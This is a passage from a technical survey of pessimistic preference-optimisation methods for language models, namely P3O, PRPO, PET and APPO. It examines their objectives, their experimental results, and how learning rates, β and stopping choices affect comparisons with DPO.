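Nobody can list the covered policies of a language model, so Gupta and colleagues replace the restriction with a KL penalty that pulls the opponent towards the data policy:

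$$\max_\pi\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\min_{\pi'}\ p(\pi,\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{data}}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the data policy counts relative to the reference policy. For a fixed $\pi$ and $p$, the best opponent has a closed form, much like the optimal policy in DPO:

$$\pi'(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{-p(\pi,y)/\beta}.$$

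This opponent gives more probability to responses that the current policy rarely beats. Substituting it back into the problem removes $\pi'$ but leaves the logarithm of an average over responses. A small batch gives a biased estimate of that logarithm's gradient.

Gupta and colleagues therefore fix the opponent at each step as $\bar\pi$, a moving average of the policy's own earlier versions, mixed with the data policy if $\alpha>0$. A fixed opponent is never harder to beat than the worst one, so the new objective is an upper bound on the old one. Raising this bound may not raise the old objective, and the guarantee no longer applies.

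The last change replaces the set $\mathcal P$ with a penalty that anchors the preference model to its original fit $\hat p$. The complete objective, which the policy maximises and the preference model minimises, is

$$J(\pi,p)=p(\pi,\bar\pi_{\text{mix}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(y,y')\,\|\,p(y,y')\big)\big].$$

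The paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but the sign must be a plus. The preference model minimises $J$, and with a minus sign it could lower $J$ by contradicting the data.

### The P3O updates

The resulting algorithm is Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O). The policy and its moving average start at the reference policy, and the preference model starts at $\hat p$. Each step then does the following:

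1. Form the opponent $\bar\pi_{\text{mix}}$ from the moving average and, if $\alpha>0$, the data policy.
2. Sample responses from the policy and the opponent, and estimate $J$ with the current preference model.
3. Move the policy up the gradient of $J$.
4. Move the preference model down the gradient of $J$.
5. Move the average a small fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the new policy. At $\gamma=0.0025$, the average lags about 400 steps behind.

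The pessimism comes from the fourth step. Suppose the original fit gives a new response an 80% chance of beating an older one, and the preference model can adjust this pair separately. At $\lambda=32$, the value used for summarisation, the minimising probability is 79.5% if the pair has the same weight in the policy's matches as in the anchor term. If its weight in the matches is 100 times its weight in the anchor term, the probability falls to 24%. If the pair never occurs in the data, the probability falls to zero. The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy has moved beyond the data, much as a concentrability coefficient does.

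However, the moving opponent weakens this pressure. A policy wins exactly 50% against itself under any preference model, so with $\alpha=0$ the fourth step can lower the win rate only while the policy still differs from its moving average. If training converged, the anchor would pull the preference model back towards $\hat p$ on every pair that the data cover, but nothing would pull it back on other pairs.

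The anchor needs pairs of responses but no new labels. These pairs come from the data policy in the formula, but from the reference policy in the published algorithm. The difference is harmless if the two policies are similar, but if they are not, as with UltraFeedback, the preference model may be anchored on the wrong responses.

### PRPO, the version with a reward

Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) replaces P3O's general preference model with a Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$. The updates stay the same, except that the fourth step changes a reward model. If one also replaces the win probability with its log-odds, the first term of the objective becomes a difference in rewards. The resulting problem is the max-min problem behind the closed-form methods, except that those methods usually fix the opponent.

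P3O should do better when real preferences form cycles or when a response's quality depends on what it is compared with. PRPO should do better when data are scarce and one score describes the preferences well, because a reward model that ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, while a preference model may leave that pair undetermined. An adversary that lowers a response's reward makes it do worse against every opponent, but an adversary that chooses a preference model can lower the response's win rate against one opponent without changing the rest. Bradley-Terry models are a subset of preference models, so for the same tolerance the worst case over general preferences is at least as severe.

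### Tests with three responses

Gupta and colleagues first solved small games by brute force, using the objective with its closed-form opponent. Each dataset had 500 comparisons among three responses, and they varied how often $y_3$ was sampled, from never to 20% of the time. In one game, $y_1$ beat $y_2$ 55% of the time, while $y_2$ beat $y_3$ and $y_3$ beat $y_1$ 72.5% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium plays $y_3$ only 10% of the time.

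The version with $\alpha=0.1$ did consistently well in this case, especially when $y_3$ was very rare in the data. When $y_3$ was truly good, the ordinary Nash policy could do better, because a few comparisons were enough to show this. The test somewhat favoured the pessimistic methods, because the researchers used the true preferences to choose the smallest uncertainty set that contained them.

### Summarisation and helpfulness

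The language-model experiments used two tasks, TL;DR summarisation and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. For summarisation, the policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and the preference and reward models had 3 billion. For the dialogues, the policy, preference and reward models were all PaLM-based, with 8 billion parameters each.

The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, was used with an ordinary reward model. Nash-EMA is the closest control for the effect of pessimism, because it trains against a moving average of its earlier policies, as P3O does, but keeps its preference model fixed.

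Gupta and colleagues set $\alpha=0$ in all their experiments, reasoning that the reference and data policies were similar. The experiments therefore test the adversarial preference model but not the restricted opponent, the paper's main theoretical contribution.

The table gives the head-to-head win rates (%) from *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, with each method at its best checkpoint. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each pair of responses in both orders. For the last two rows, its prompt included an instruction to prefer helpful responses that were not overly verbose.

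| Task | Method | Against DPO | Against REINFORCE | Against Nash-EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | P3O | 65 | 63 | 66 |
| Summarisation | PRPO | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Helpfulness | P3O | 69 | 54 | 33 |
| Helpfulness | PRPO | 62 | 46 | 24 |
| Helpfulness, concise | P3O | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Helpfulness, concise | PRPO | 59 | 59 | 58 |

On summarisation, both pessimistic methods beat all three baselines. Their lead grew with longer training, because DPO in particular declined. At the last checkpoint, P3O beat DPO 72% of the time, Nash-EMA 70%, and p-DPO, the DPO variant with a forward KL penalty, 67%. But REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods according to the models used in training, which is the usual sign of overoptimisation.

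The exception is helpfulness, where Nash-EMA beat P3O 67% of the time and PRPO 76%, and REINFORCE beat PRPO 54% to 46%. Responses from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were 40% to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's responses and more than half of Nash-EMA's were lists, while responses from the pessimistic methods stayed closer to the data. Gupta and colleagues attribute Nash-EMA's win to Gemini's bias toward long answers, and the results under the concise prompt support this explanation.

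The same concern applies to summarisation, where the prompt favoured the pessimistic methods by describing the judge as someone who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". Summaries from P3O and PRPO ended up about as long as the average preferred summary in the data, while those from all three baselines were longer. Length alone may therefore explain some of the 58% to 66% win rates. In one published example, a woman asks about knee and pelvic pain when running, a year after having a baby. Nash-EMA's summary mentions the baby, but P3O's and PRPO's do not.

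Even so, the adversary's effect on length and lists is useful evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all members of a reward ensemble could overrate lists, in which case disagreement between them did not reveal the error. An adversarial model does not depend on existing disagreement. The fourth step of P3O lowers the score on lists if the labels allow it, and the anchor prevents this if raters really did prefer lists.

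P3O beat PRPO 53% of the time on summarisation and 59% on helpfulness, but only 51% under the concise prompt. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to general preference models. The experiments do not show that preference cycles were the reason, because a network that takes both responses as input together may just predict preferences more accurately.

The paper contradicts itself about how far the policies moved from the reference. The text says that REINFORCE kept a lower KL divergence than P3O and PRPO on summarisation, and concludes that pessimism found good policies far from the reference. But the cited figure's caption says that the pessimistic methods had consistently lower KL divergence on both tasks. This experiment is therefore not reliable evidence for either claim.

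### PET: making the reward model pessimistic first

P3O has to train two networks against each other, which can be unstable. Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoids this by using best-of-$n$ sampling as the policy. It solves

$$\min_r\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_n}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]+\lambda\,\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

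where $\Pi_n$ contains the best-of-$n$ policies for all candidate rewards, and $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss on the labels. The inner maximum needs no training. If the goal is a high score under $r$, the best way to choose among $n$ samples is to use $r$ itself.

PET starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, it draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one that scores highest. It then updates the model to lower that response's score, raise the score of a response from the reference policy, and reduce the loss on a batch of labels. If the top response was overrated, its score drops until another response scores highest, and PET then lowers that one's score. Where the labels support a high score, lowering it increases the label loss, which limits the drop. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty when choosing a response, whereas PET changes the reward model itself, so a developer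 can use the changed model in later training.

The published guarantee for PET resembles Liu and colleagues' guarantee without the KL term. It compares PET only with other best-of-$n$ policies that the data cover, and its bound on the value gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. But the proof assumes that the chosen reward is also the worst case for the final policy. This is true at a saddle point, but a general reward class may not have one.

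A small example shows how the theorem can fail. The labels compare only $a_0$ with $a_3$, the reference policy always gives $a_3$, and the sampler often draws all four responses.

| Response | True reward | Rival reward | Third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true reward and the rival fit the labels equally well, and the third candidate fits them worse. PET selects the rival because the best policy under it scores only 0.99, and the final policy then picks the worthless $a_2$. Best-of-$n$ with the third candidate would have picked $a_0$, which the data cover and which earns 0.5. More comparisons between $a_0$ and $a_3$ do not help.

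### Dropping the KL penalty

Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, using Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to compare the outputs with human summaries. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gains were 9.8 percentage points with 16 samples, 4.6 with 32 and 2.6 with 128.

They then used the fine-tuned reward model, trained with 64 samples, in PPO. The table gives win rates against human summaries, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

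| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model produced very poor summaries, while training against the PET model gave the best result in the table. The PET policy's KL divergence of 114 shows that a policy can move far from its reference and still produce good summaries. However, PET scored only 0.6 points higher than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

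The theorem does not cover this use of PET. Best-of-64 sampling makes a response at most 64 times as likely as it is under the sampling model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log 64\approx4.2$. PPO took the policy far beyond the region where PET had searched for overrated responses. The PPO run also lasted only one epoch, which limits drift even without a penalty.

Xu and colleagues ran the comparison with two random seeds, and the table shows the averages with standard errors. In the IMDB task, a model continues a film review with positive sentiment, and the model that produced the preference labels also scores the continuation. The last column gives the win rate of PPO with PET in direct comparisons of summaries.

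| Method | Win rate against human summaries (%) | IMDB score (%) | PPO with PET wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.5 ± 0.3 | 92.0 ± 0.2 | 57.2 ± 0.0 |
| DPO | 37.5 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 0.0 | 51.2 ± 1.2 |
| RPO | 33.6 ± 0.4 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 62.0 ± 3.6 |
| χPO | 38.2 ± 1.0 | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 55.0 ± 2.2 |
| PPO with PET | 41.4 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 2.2 | – |

PPO with PET had the highest average on both tasks but practically tied with DPO in direct comparisons. Its IMDB score was 98.3% on the first seed, so its score on the second must have been about 93.9%, below DPO's. Two seeds are too few to rank methods this close together.

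### APPO for control tasks

The adversarial approach also works outside language. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study agents such as simulated robots, where raters compare whole trajectories of states and actions. The learner has labelled trajectory pairs and unlabelled trajectories, both from the same data policy $\mu$. It does not know how the environment responds to actions, unlike in text generation, where the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token.

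Their method, Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization (APPO), keeps the adversarial reward $r$ close to the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$ with the penalty

$$\mathcal E(r;\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big)\Big|,$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory. The penalty needs no labels, so the unlabelled trajectories are enough to compute it. Kang and Oh say that simply penalising a worse fit to the labels would not give the same statistical guarantee.

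In principle, the adversary must know how much reward the current policy would earn, which would normally require running it. APPO avoids this by training an action-value function $f$ instead of a reward. At step $h$ of a trajectory, $f_h(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. A standard identity gives the policy's advantage over the data policy from recorded states alone:

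$$V^\pi-V^\mu=\sum_h\mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[f_h(s_h,a)\big]-f_h(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit $\hat r$ to the preference labels and a model of the environment to the unlabelled trajectories.
2. Choose the $f$ that minimises the policy's advantage plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. The environment model converts $f$ into the reward that the penalty requires.
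3. Multiply the policy's probability for each action by $e^{\eta f_h(s,a)}$ and rescale, where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, and return the average of all the policies.

Kang and Oh prove a bound on the amount of data needed to come within a given distance of the optimal policy. Like the bound of Zhan and colleagues, it requires the data to cover whole trajectories. But APPO needs no search over an explicit confidence set, and Kang and Oh describe it as the first offline method for preferences with both such a bound and a practical implementation. On continuous control tasks, a version with neural networks performed about as well as the best existing methods, so the advance is mainly in proving a bound for a practical method.

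### What the extra model costs

Adversarial methods need more networks than a direct loss such as DPO, and a large number of new responses.

| Method | Networks trained | Other networks kept | Responses generated in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without a supervised loss | Policy | Reference policy | None |
| P3O or PRPO | Policy and preference or reward model | Reference policy, moving average, original preference or reward model | From the policy and the opponent at every step |
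| PET with best-of-$n$ | Reward model | Sampling model | $n$ per prompt, plus one from the reference policy |
| PET with PPO | Reward model, then policy and PPO's value network | Sampling model, then the PET reward model | As above, plus PPO's own samples |

If each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, each frozen one takes 2, and every network has 8 billion parameters, DPO needs roughly 144 gigabytes of memory and P3O roughly 304, before counting activations. PPO with a KL penalty needs roughly 288, because it also trains a value network. P3O therefore needs about twice as much memory as DPO but little more than standard RLHF.

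Generating responses adds to the training time. P3O's summarisation run had 20,000 steps with batches of 32, so the policy and its opponent generated roughly 1.3 million summaries in total. One pass of PET with $n=64$ over a dataset the size of TL;DR's (92,900 comparisons) needs about 5.9 million responses. However, PET's sampling model never changes, so a developer can store these responses and reuse them when tuning $\lambda$. Xu and colleagues ran their experiments on two 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs, though only with models of 1 billion parameters.

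P3O, PRPO and PET with PPO each produce a single policy that takes no more compute to run than one trained with DPO. PET with best-of-64 sampling skips policy training but has to generate and score 64 responses for every answer.

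## Learning rates, regularisation strength and stopping

A policy can stay close to its data because training has barely moved it. A small learning rate, a strong KL penalty or an early stop can keep a policy's win rate from declining, even if its loss contains no pessimism. The win rate can also decline under a pessimistic method if the training steps are too large. A result is therefore hard to attribute to pessimism without knowing what these settings do.

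### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one comparison, let $h$ be the log-ratio gap between winner and loser:

$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference policy is constant, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big].$$

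Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ subtracts $\alpha$ times this gradient from the parameters, so the $\beta$ at the front scales each step just as the learning rate does. The $\beta$ inside the logistic function sets how far the policy must move before the loss flattens. The weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 at $\beta h=\log 19\approx2.94$, where the policy's implicit reward gives the winner a 95% chance of being preferred.

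The table shows the gap required for a fitted preference of 95%. For χPO, the calculation assumes that the winner's probability rises and the loser's falls by the same factor.

| $\beta$ | Log-ratio gap in DPO | Log-ratio gap in χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 294 | 11.3 |

Dividing $\beta$ by ten multiplies the gap by ten in DPO but increases it much less in χPO, because large probability ratios add directly to χPO's implicit reward. No learning rate gives DPO this property. However, the benefit depends on the winner becoming more likely. If the winner's probability stays the same and the loser's falls, χPO at $\beta=0.1$ needs a gap of about 28, nearly the same as DPO.

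### Why the optimiser matters

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that lowering $\beta$ under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also lowers the effective learning rate. To see how much this matters, suppose that training uses one pair and that the squared length of $\nabla_\theta h$ stays at a constant $G$. The gap then grows by $\alpha\beta G\,\sigma(-\beta h)$ per step. Treating the steps as continuous and integrating, the number needed to reach a fitted preference of 95% is

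$$\frac{\log 19+19-1}{\alpha\beta^2G}\approx\frac{20.9}{\alpha\beta^2G}.$$

Most language-model training uses Adam or a similar optimiser instead of SGD. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator. If Adam's steps widen the gap at a constant rate, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 has the following effects.

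| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Movement early in training | One tenth as far | Unchanged |
| Steps to reach a fitted preference of 95% | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |

Lowering $\beta$ can therefore keep the policy closer to the reference in a short SGD run, even though it weakens the KL penalty. With Adam, lowering $\beta$ doesn't change how fast the policy moves at first, but the policy has to move further before the loss flattens. This is consistent with the tests of Huang and colleagues, where DPO collapsed within one epoch at $\beta=0.005$. Under SGD, the policy at $\beta=0.005$ should have moved less in its first epoch than the one at $\beta=0.05$, which did well.

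The cancellation is incomplete if a developer clips the gradient norm before Adam processes it, as is common, because $\beta$ then affects how often the clipping applies. Adam can also cancel part of the flattening. With its usual settings, it averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, so its steps hardly get shorter if the gradients of all pairs shrink together over a longer period. Adam cannot change the balance between pairs or the gap at which the gradients from conflicting labels cancel. If 95% of raters prefer one response, that gap is $2.94/\beta$ under either optimiser.

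*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* proposes a loss that has the same optimum as DPO but whose steps do not scale with $\beta$. Dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ and subtracting a constant is one way to get this result:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-\beta h}\big)-\log 2\Big].$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes $-h/2$, which never flattens. A developer who uses that limit can restrain the policy only through the learning rate and the stopping time.

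A larger $\beta$ scales up the gradient but also makes the loss flatten sooner, and these two effects are easy to confuse. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) attributes slightly worse results at large $\beta$ to overly aggressive updates, which accounts for only the first effect. The study found only modest differences between values of $\beta$ and little sensitivity to the learning rate. Its task was deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and every preference pair contained both the correct and the incorrect label, so there were no uncovered responses for the policy to drift towards.

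### What the learning-rate sweeps found

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) reports DPO runs over a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from one family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Published defaults are therefore a weak basis for comparing methods on new data.

Different methods also need different settings. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists separate learning rates for DPO and N-DPO, the normalised version of DPO.

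| Model | DPO learning rate | N-DPO learning rate | DPO $\beta$ values tried | N-DPO $\beta$ values tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | $1\times10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 3 |
| OLMo 7B | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.03 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 3 |

N-DPO's learning rate is about three times DPO's for every model, and its range of $\beta$ is at least ten times higher. Using the same learning rate and $\beta$ for both methods would put one of them at a disadvantage.

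To save compute, *Pre-DPO* (2025), which tests a DPO variant with a different reference model, tunes $\beta$ and the learning rate in two stages. For DPO, it first tries seven values of $\beta$ at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-7}$, then tries four other learning rates with the two best values. This takes 15 runs instead of the 35 needed for a full grid. The search can miss the best combination if a value of $\beta$ that does badly at the first learning rate would do well at another.

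Sweeps of pessimistic or uncertainty-aware methods are rarer and often leave out the baseline. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests two variants of its method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at three learning rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, and two training lengths, 52 and 104 updates. Those twelve runs do not include DPO. In the main comparison on 224 prompts, the same two variants beat a single DPO model 56% and 60% of the time. The standard error is about 3 points, so a modest gain from tuning DPO could remove much of the smaller lead.

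The PEPO experiments have a similar gap, as Barla and colleagues report no learning-rate sweep. They trained both PEPO and DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with $\beta=0.1$. They also kept the batch size at 64 while splitting the data among the ensemble members, so one epoch on UltraFeedback is about 950 updates for DPO but about 320 for each member of a three-member ensemble. Part of PEPO's stability over epochs could come from each member receiving fewer updates per epoch. Plotting win rates against updates, or training a single model on one third of the data, would help separate this effect from that of taking the minimum.

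The rival methods also used fixed settings. χPO ran at $\beta=0.1$, and the supervised loss added to DPO had a weight of 0.005. That loss trained the policy to imitate losing responses as well as winning ones, whereas Liu and colleagues had used only the winning ones. Including the losing responses probably weakened the baseline, since the supervised term then partly opposed DPO's push away from them.

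### Two learning rates in adversarial training

P3O and PRPO have one learning rate for the policy, $\eta_\pi$, and another for the preference or reward model, $\eta_p$. The ratio of the two rates determines whether the scores of overrated responses fall before the policy has moved far towards them.

A simplified game shows the effect. Let $x$ be how far the policy has shifted towards an untested response, $s$ the response's current score and $\hat s>0$ its originally fitted score. The policy maximises and the preference model minimises

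$$J(x,s)=xs+\frac{\lambda}{2}(s-\hat s)^2.$$

For a given $x$, the lowest value of $J$ is at $s=\hat s-x/\lambda$. Substituting this gives a worst-case value of $x\hat s-x^2/(2\lambda)$, which is highest at $x^\star=\lambda\hat s$. If both players take small gradient steps, starting from $x=0$ and $s=\hat s$, their motion follows

$$\dot x=\eta_\pi s,\qquad \dot s=-\eta_p\big[x+\lambda(s-\hat s)\big].$$

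The policy approaches $x^\star$ without overshooting only if $\eta_p/\eta_\pi\ge4/\lambda^2$. The table gives the furthest point it reaches when $\lambda=1$.

| $\eta_p/\eta_\pi$ | Furthest shift, as a multiple of $x^\star$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 4 or more | 1.0 |

When the preference model learns very slowly, training initially resembles ordinary reward maximisation, and stopping at the wrong time leaves the policy far beyond the pessimistic solution. A preference model that learns too fast can diverge. In this game, each of its steps multiplies its distance from the best response by $1-\eta_p\lambda$, so the distance grows if $\eta_p\lambda$ exceeds 2. Learning too fast can also make a neural preference model fit the noise in each small batch of generated responses and lose accuracy on the original comparisons.

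The theory of two-speed gradient descent-ascent supports giving the preference model a higher learning rate than the policy. The standard convergence results assume that the preference model's minimisation problem is strongly convex, with positive curvature in every direction. They require the policy's learning rate to be lower by a factor that grows with the square of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Even then, they guarantee only a stationary point of the worst-case objective, which may not be the best policy. P3O does not satisfy the convexity assumption, because its anchor term provides no curvature for pairs that the data do not cover. The theory therefore gives no usable ratio of learning rates for a language model.

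The settings in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* follow the same general advice.

| Setting | Summarisation | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Preference or reward model learning rate | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Data-fit weight $\lambda$ | 32 | 64 |
| Moving-average rate $\gamma$ | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
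| KL weight $\beta$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

The preference model's learning rate is 2.5 to 5 times the policy's. These ratios cannot be compared directly with those in the simplified game, because the same parameter change can affect two networks' outputs by different amounts. The moving-average rate adds a third speed, at which the opponent follows the policy. A faster average would keep the opponent close to the policy and leave the adversary little to lower, while a slower one would leave the opponent close to the reference policy.

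APPO, the method for control tasks, avoids the problem of a slow adversary by solving for the worst-case value function again in every round. For its multiplicative policy updates, with $|\mathcal A|$ actions, a maximum trajectory reward of $R$ and $T$ rounds, Kang and Oh set the step size to

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{R^2T}}.$$

More rounds mean smaller steps, but the number of rounds involves a trade-off. Let $H$ be the length of a trajectory, $N$ the number of unlabelled trajectory pairs and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of candidate value functions. The relevant part of their error bound is proportional to

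$$RH\left(\sqrt{\frac{HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}\right).$$

The first term grows with the number of rounds $T$ because more updates can produce more policies, and the estimates must be accurate for all of them. The second term is the loss from updating the policy gradually, and it shrinks as $T$ grows. The best $T$ is proportional to $\sqrt N$, so halving this part of the error takes four times as many rounds and therefore sixteen times as many unlabelled pairs.

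### Beta in the P3O comparison

Gupta and colleagues tuned their baselines over seven values of $\beta$, from $10^{-5}$ to 10. On summarisation, DPO reached its highest win rate at $\beta=1$ and REINFORCE at $\beta=0.1$. Both declined badly at $10^{-4}$ and below. REINFORCE also overoptimised at 0.01 and 0.001, where its training preference stayed near 100% while Gemini's ratings of its summaries kept falling.

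P3O and PRPO ran at $\beta=10^{-5}$. Their objective is a win probability, so a gain of one percentage point offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 1,000. The KL penalty was practically absent, and the adversarial model was the main restraint on the policy. This is good evidence that pessimism can replace a KL penalty, but this $\beta$ is not directly comparable with REINFORCE's, which weighs KL divergence against a reward on another scale.

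The comparison is weaker evidence that a well-tuned DPO would lose. All the baselines used a policy learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which no sweep varied. The summarisation runs were long enough for about seven passes over the TL;DR comparisons. With the learning rate fixed, a large $\beta$ was the only setting in the sweep that could restrain DPO. On helpfulness, the chosen value was apparently 10, the top of the range, where a fitted preference of 95% needs a log-ratio gap of only 0.29. The researchers note that this DPO model did not deviate far from the reference. A lower learning rate with a smaller $\beta$ might have let it learn more before its performance declined.

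The pessimistic methods also had more settings to tune. On summarisation, the listed values of $\lambda$, the preference model's learning rate and the opponent mixture $\alpha$ allow up to 70 combinations, compared with seven for each baseline. On helpfulness, the listed values allow only four, so extra tuning does not explain P3O's lead over DPO there.

### When to stop

Stopping early is the simplest way to limit overoptimisation, but a developer needs to know when quality has peaked. In experiments by Barla and colleagues, the DPO loss on held-out comparisons, which is the obvious signal, did not identify the peak, and higher validation losses went with better win rates. Mahadik reports a similar problem for tuning, where the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks.

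One reason is that the loss penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a policy ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and its implicit reward gap has magnitude 1 on every pair. Its average loss is 0.56. If all the gaps grow to magnitude 3, the loss rises to 0.80, although the policy ranks the same pairs correctly. Its responses may still be improving, because it now puts more probability on the responses it ranks higher.

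Held-out accuracy avoids this problem, but like the loss, it is measured only on recorded responses, so it cannot detect a decline in the quality of the policy's new responses.

### What a fair comparison has to tune

A fair test should tune the learning rate, $\beta$, the number of updates and any method-specific weights for every method, with a similar number of runs for each. Because the best learning rate depends on $\beta$, varying only one of them can favour whichever method suits the fixed value. The test should also plot quality against KL divergence from the reference policy. If DPO and a pessimistic method follow the same curve, any advantage of the pessimistic method comes only from stopping at a better point on it, whereas higher quality at the same KL divergence shows that the method has found better responses.

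Choosing the settings is harder because an offline learner has no true reward to consult. There are three main substitutes:

- **A reward model trained on separate labels.** This needs no new data, but its labels come from the same data policy, so it may overrate the same uncovered responses.
- **An outside judge, such as a stronger language model.** It can rate new responses, but its ratings are new preference labels, and tuning on them is no longer strictly offline.
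- **Benchmarks with checkable answers.** These provide a reliable signal for mathematics or code but may say little about open-ended writing.

Gupta and colleagues used Gemini both to choose settings and checkpoints and to report the results, which inflates every method's scores. They saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so seven values of $\beta$ give 280 candidates. If all 280 were equally good and each measured win rate had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest would be nearly 6 points too high on average. With 70 combinations of settings, there would be 2,800 candidates and an excess of about 7 points. The extra inflation for P3O is therefore only about 1 point, too little to explain its lead on summarisation. Testing the selected models on new prompts, preferably with a different judge, would remove most of this bias.

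Mahadik found that intermediate checkpoints can indicate early, and with little compute, which settings will do well, which reduces the number of full runs. But each dataset still needs its own search. For a developer who cannot afford the ratings for that search, a method's performance across a plausible range of settings matters more than its best score. By that standard, χPO did better than DPO on summarisation, because its win rate varied far less with $\beta$ and the number of epochs.

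## Reward models and direct training compared

DPO and the reward-model route are equivalent only when the models are unrestricted and training is exact. In practice, they fit different numbers of parameters to the same labels, and only the reward-model route also trains on the policy's own responses. Many papers therefore call that route "online", even when it uses no new preference labels.

### When the reward is simpler than the policy

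Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two routes for linear rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies, $\pi_\theta(y|x)\propto e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$, with $d_P$ features. Ignoring constants and coverage, they bound the shortfall in KL-regularised value after $n$ comparisons by

$$\text{reward route: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

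The policy's features must be able to express both the reward and the reference policy, so their number, $d_P$, can be much larger than the number of reward features, $d_R$. Suppose $d_R=10$, $d_P=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Comparisons | Reward route, published bound | DPO, published bound | Reward route, sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
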